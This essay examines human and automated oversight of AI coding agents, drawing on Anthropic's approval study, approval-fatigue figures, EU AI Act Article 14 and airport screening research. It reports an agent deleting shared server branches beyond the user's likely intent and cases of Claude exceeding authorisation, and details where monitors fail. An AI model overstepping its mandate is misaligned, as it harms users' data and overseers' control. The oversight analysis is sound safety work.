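AI agents that write software often ask a person for permission before they act, and the person nearly always says yes. In a study by Anthropic, which makes one of these agents, people refused only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, so it has an interest in this result. The participants also had nothing of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work may do better. Most participants missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so growing tired of the requests was probably not the main reason.

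EU law will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware that they may trust the systems too much. This awareness is hard to test and may not help an overseer find a particular error. Airports test screeners more directly, by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and counting how many each screener finds.

### What the approver sees

To fix a bug for a developer, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on her computer and uses the results to decide what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file change and every command. The developer sees each proposed action and allows or refuses it. She can also tell the agent not to ask again about a given kind of command.

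Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products used approvals like these in April 2026. They note that a single task, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of approval requests.

Some harmful commands look ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. To catch this, an approver would have to notice that the command referred to the server, and they would probably be thinking about something else.

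Approval fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to each approval request as requests accumulate. Anthropic gives this as a reason for replacing most requests with an automated check. It first reported that users approved 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

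### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Approver | Requests approved | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the harmful requests | 99% | 100 |
| Refuses 300 requests, including all the harmful ones | 97% | 100 |
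| Refuses 300 requests at random | 97% | 3 |
| Approves everything without reading it | 100% | 0 |

The perfect approver approves a larger share of actions than Claude Code's users do. Two of the other approvers approve exactly 97% of actions, but one stops every harmful action and the other stops almost none.

The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have started making fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

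Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is good evidence that people read plans. But someone can reject a plan just because she prefers a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that users would refuse many more commands if they read those too. To find out whether people pay attention to commands, researchers have to show them some that are known to be harmful.

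### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command from an AI agent, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

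The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. From these figures we can also work out what would happen if both had to approve each command. For every 100 harmful actions:

| Who checks | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17 | 83 |
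| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5 | 95 |
| Person, all sessions | 14 | 86 |
| Automated check | 89 | 11 |
| Person and automated check together | 90 | 10 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped fewer than one more harmful action in 100. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had spotted these as often as the rest, they would have caught about 17, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

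The fall from 17% to 5% suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was random, the evidence for fatigue would be much stronger.

Fatigue during the session can't explain why testers approved 83% of the commands early on. Some may have been in the habit of clicking "yes" at work, and others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026). How much they knew about dangerous commands matters because rest can't make up for not knowing what a command does.

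Having no personal stake probably affected the testers too. A tester who approves the deletion of a made-up database loses nothing and finishes sooner. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to how well an engineer protects her own company's data, but it is good evidence that asking for approval doesn't by itself make people look closely.

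### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, which includes the automated check, though most subscribers no longer pay separately for the check. The company commissioned the study and published the results when it was making the check the default. It has an interest in people leaving its agents to work longer without interruption. An independent group should repeat the study with its own choice of commands.

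Anthropic's earlier results were worse. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,900 harmless requests in the earlier example.

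The check is an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. A quick first pass flags commands that might be dangerous, and a second pass reasons about them. In most of the dangerous commands it missed that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a set of proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

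The user has an advantage over any automated check because she knows what she meant. This is one of Wang and colleagues' main arguments for keeping people involved. The study with 1,053 testers didn't test this advantage, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had no real project or wishes of their own.

Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice, noting that none of the 21 products they examined relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

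Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which kind of session to run, and an AI model judged the harm. Also, if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions of one kind more often than the other, the percentages would differ even if both kinds were equally safe.

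Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but notes that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would like to find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it described the check as "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Such people may be rare, and those who think they are that careful have little way of knowing whether they are right.

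### The "brain fry" survey

People who supervise AI all day may get tired in a way they do notice. In March 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their mental capacity. The researchers call this "AI brain fry".

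Oversight seemed to be the most tiring part of using AI. The survey defined it as how much AI tools needed a worker to monitor them directly, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight had 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers with "brain fry" also made 39% more major mistakes than workers without it, according to People Managing People's *There’s a Name for What’s Happening to Your Employees’ Judgment*.

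The workers reported these mistakes themselves and nobody checked their work, so the true difference could be larger or smaller, as with tired doctors' reports of their own errors.

People could answer yes only if they thought AI had caused their fatigue, so the question's wording encouraged them to blame AI. The question also covered any time they had felt this way, so the 14% includes people who had felt it only once.

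The survey can't show that overseeing AI causes fatigue or mistakes. Demanding jobs may involve both more oversight and more tiredness, and the researchers say they often saw brain fry in people others considered high performers. BCG, a consultancy, advises companies on how to use AI, and one of its researchers told Rogelberg that managers have an important role in redesigning work around it. The findings may still be right, but they would be more convincing if researchers had assigned workers to different amounts of oversight and counted their errors.

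More importantly for self-monitoring, the survey could identify only people who had noticed their fatigue. One, a finance director, described going back and forth with AI until they could no longer tell whether the work made sense, then sensibly leaving it until the next day. Someone in the same state who felt fine would have answered "no" and carried on working.

### What EU law asks of overseers

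The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the doctors in the trials of AI advice showed when they followed wrong recommendations.

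These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 14 probably won't cover most coding agents unless someone uses them for one of the high-risk purposes.

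It is unclear how to test whether an overseer is aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define clear standards for this. A questionnaire would not be enough, because most of Anthropic's testers would probably have agreed that people trust AI too much and still approved the dangerous command. Faulty advice also misled many of the doctors in Pakistan, despite their training.

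The requirement also depends mostly on the supplier. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this doesn't adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. For example, a supplier could provide clear warnings and good training, but an employer could still give each overseer so many cases that she has ten seconds for each.

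Under another part of Article 14, when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image of their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Like the limits on pilots' hours, this rule applies however confident people feel, so it doesn't rely on their awareness of their own errors. It doesn't explicitly require the second check to be blind. There is also an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

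### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports can measure how well screeners are checking bags without asking the screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a fake image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately tells her whether it was fake. If it was, she looks at the bag again without it. Airports usually add fakes to between 1% and 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few.

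*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed screeners' scores on about 1.2 million fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real banned items through security. Screeners who found more fakes also found more of the real items. Overall, screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing, which would raise the pass rate from 79% to roughly 85%.

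Screeners scored higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, so an airport can't assume that a screener who finds 90% of the fakes would find 90% of real weapons. At another airport, screeners thought that about a third of the fakes looked unrealistic. A screener may also relax once the system tells her that a bag contains no fake, which is one reason Buser and colleagues recommend keeping the covert tests.

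A reliable score takes a lot of fakes. The researchers measured reliability by comparing screeners' scores on two sets of fakes, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the fakes were hard enough. If *r* is the reliability of one test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 200 fakes, the reliability would therefore be about 0.82, and with 50, 0.54. In the last six months of the study, screeners needed 189 fakes to reach 0.7. By then most were finding nearly all the fakes, so the scores no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners had either improved or seen the same fakes before.

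### Whether screeners get worse over time

Airports can also use the fakes to see whether people miss more as they go on working. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 fakes from sessions of up to 25 minutes. Screeners found slightly fewer as a session went on, especially when they had many bags to check. One standard deviation of extra time lowered the odds of finding a fake by about 2.5%, which would take someone from finding 85% of fakes to 84.7%. The differences between individual screeners were much larger.

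*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 screeners in sessions of up to an hour. Their detection rate stayed stable unless they had to work fast. Then they spent less time on each image and missed more. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94% of the fakes at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

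The screeners in the 2023 experiment could stop early if they felt tired or unfocused, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether their performance would have held up for the full hour or whether they noticed they were tiring and stopped in time, which would mean their self-monitoring worked well.

These declines are far smaller than the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. Among other differences between the jobs, screeners are trained in what to look for, do nothing else during a session, and learn straight away when they have missed a fake. A developer has to interrupt her own work for each request, and may not find out for days that she approved a harmful one.

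### Whether the fakes help people find more

People tend to miss things that rarely appear. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment with artificial baggage images in which people missed four times the share of targets when 1% of images contained one as when half did. Adding fake targets makes targets less rare, so it could improve detection as well as measure it.

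The evidence that bursts of frequent targets help people detect rare ones is mixed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study of airport screeners in which people became better at finding weapons when a set of bags contained many of them, and the improvement carried over to the next set, in which weapons were rare again. Chen and Howe report that after such bursts, both airport screeners and people who check cervical smears for cancer became better at telling targets from harmless images. But untrained volunteers in an earlier experiment only reported targets more often, whether or not they were there. The effect also wore off within a few dozen images.

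Chen and Howe ran two experiments, with 34 young adults in each. In the first, observers looked for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two observers checked each image independently. In the other, one observer checked each image, but extra images that always contained a T raised the share of images with a T to 44%. Observers got feedback only on the extra images. In both conditions, other people reviewed some of the answers.

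The extra images led to more correct detections but probably also to more false alarms, and it was unclear whether people had become better at telling images with a target from empty ones. The second experiment, which used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, had a similar result. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying the method in hospitals. Their standard was demanding, though, because they compared one observer who saw extra images with two observers who didn't. The extra images also made people search for longer. In the first experiment, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image was empty, rather than 14.

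Feedback doesn't always help either. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, did not support using feedback to keep people from missing rare fake IDs.

Targets appeared far more often in most of this research than they do at airports. Fakes in 3% of bags may improve detection much less than targets in 44% or 50% of images. Test images are therefore better supported as a measurement than as a way to keep people alert.

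### Test requests for people who approve AI actions

A company could insert fake dangerous requests into its developers' ordinary work, much as Anthropic did in its study. The agent would never run the commands, and anyone who approved one would learn of the mistake at once. The fakes would have to be realistic, as would the decoy fingerprints proposed for the FBI.

The fakes might be worth using even if they made developers refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose that refusing a harmless command wastes two minutes and repairing the damage from a harmful one takes ten hours. Refusing a command would then save time on average if it had more than about a one in 300 chance of being harmful.

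Measuring how well each developer checks requests would take time. A developer who answers 100 requests a day, 3% of them fake, would see 100 fakes in about seven working weeks. A team of 50 would see 150 fakes a day, so the company could quickly learn how well the team as a whole was checking. The extra interruptions might also lead more developers to turn off the requests, as they already do in a quarter of sessions.

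If an automated check handled the routine requests, people would have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. But their performance would be harder to measure. A developer who decided on only five requests a day, with one fake a week, would need about two years to see 100 fakes.
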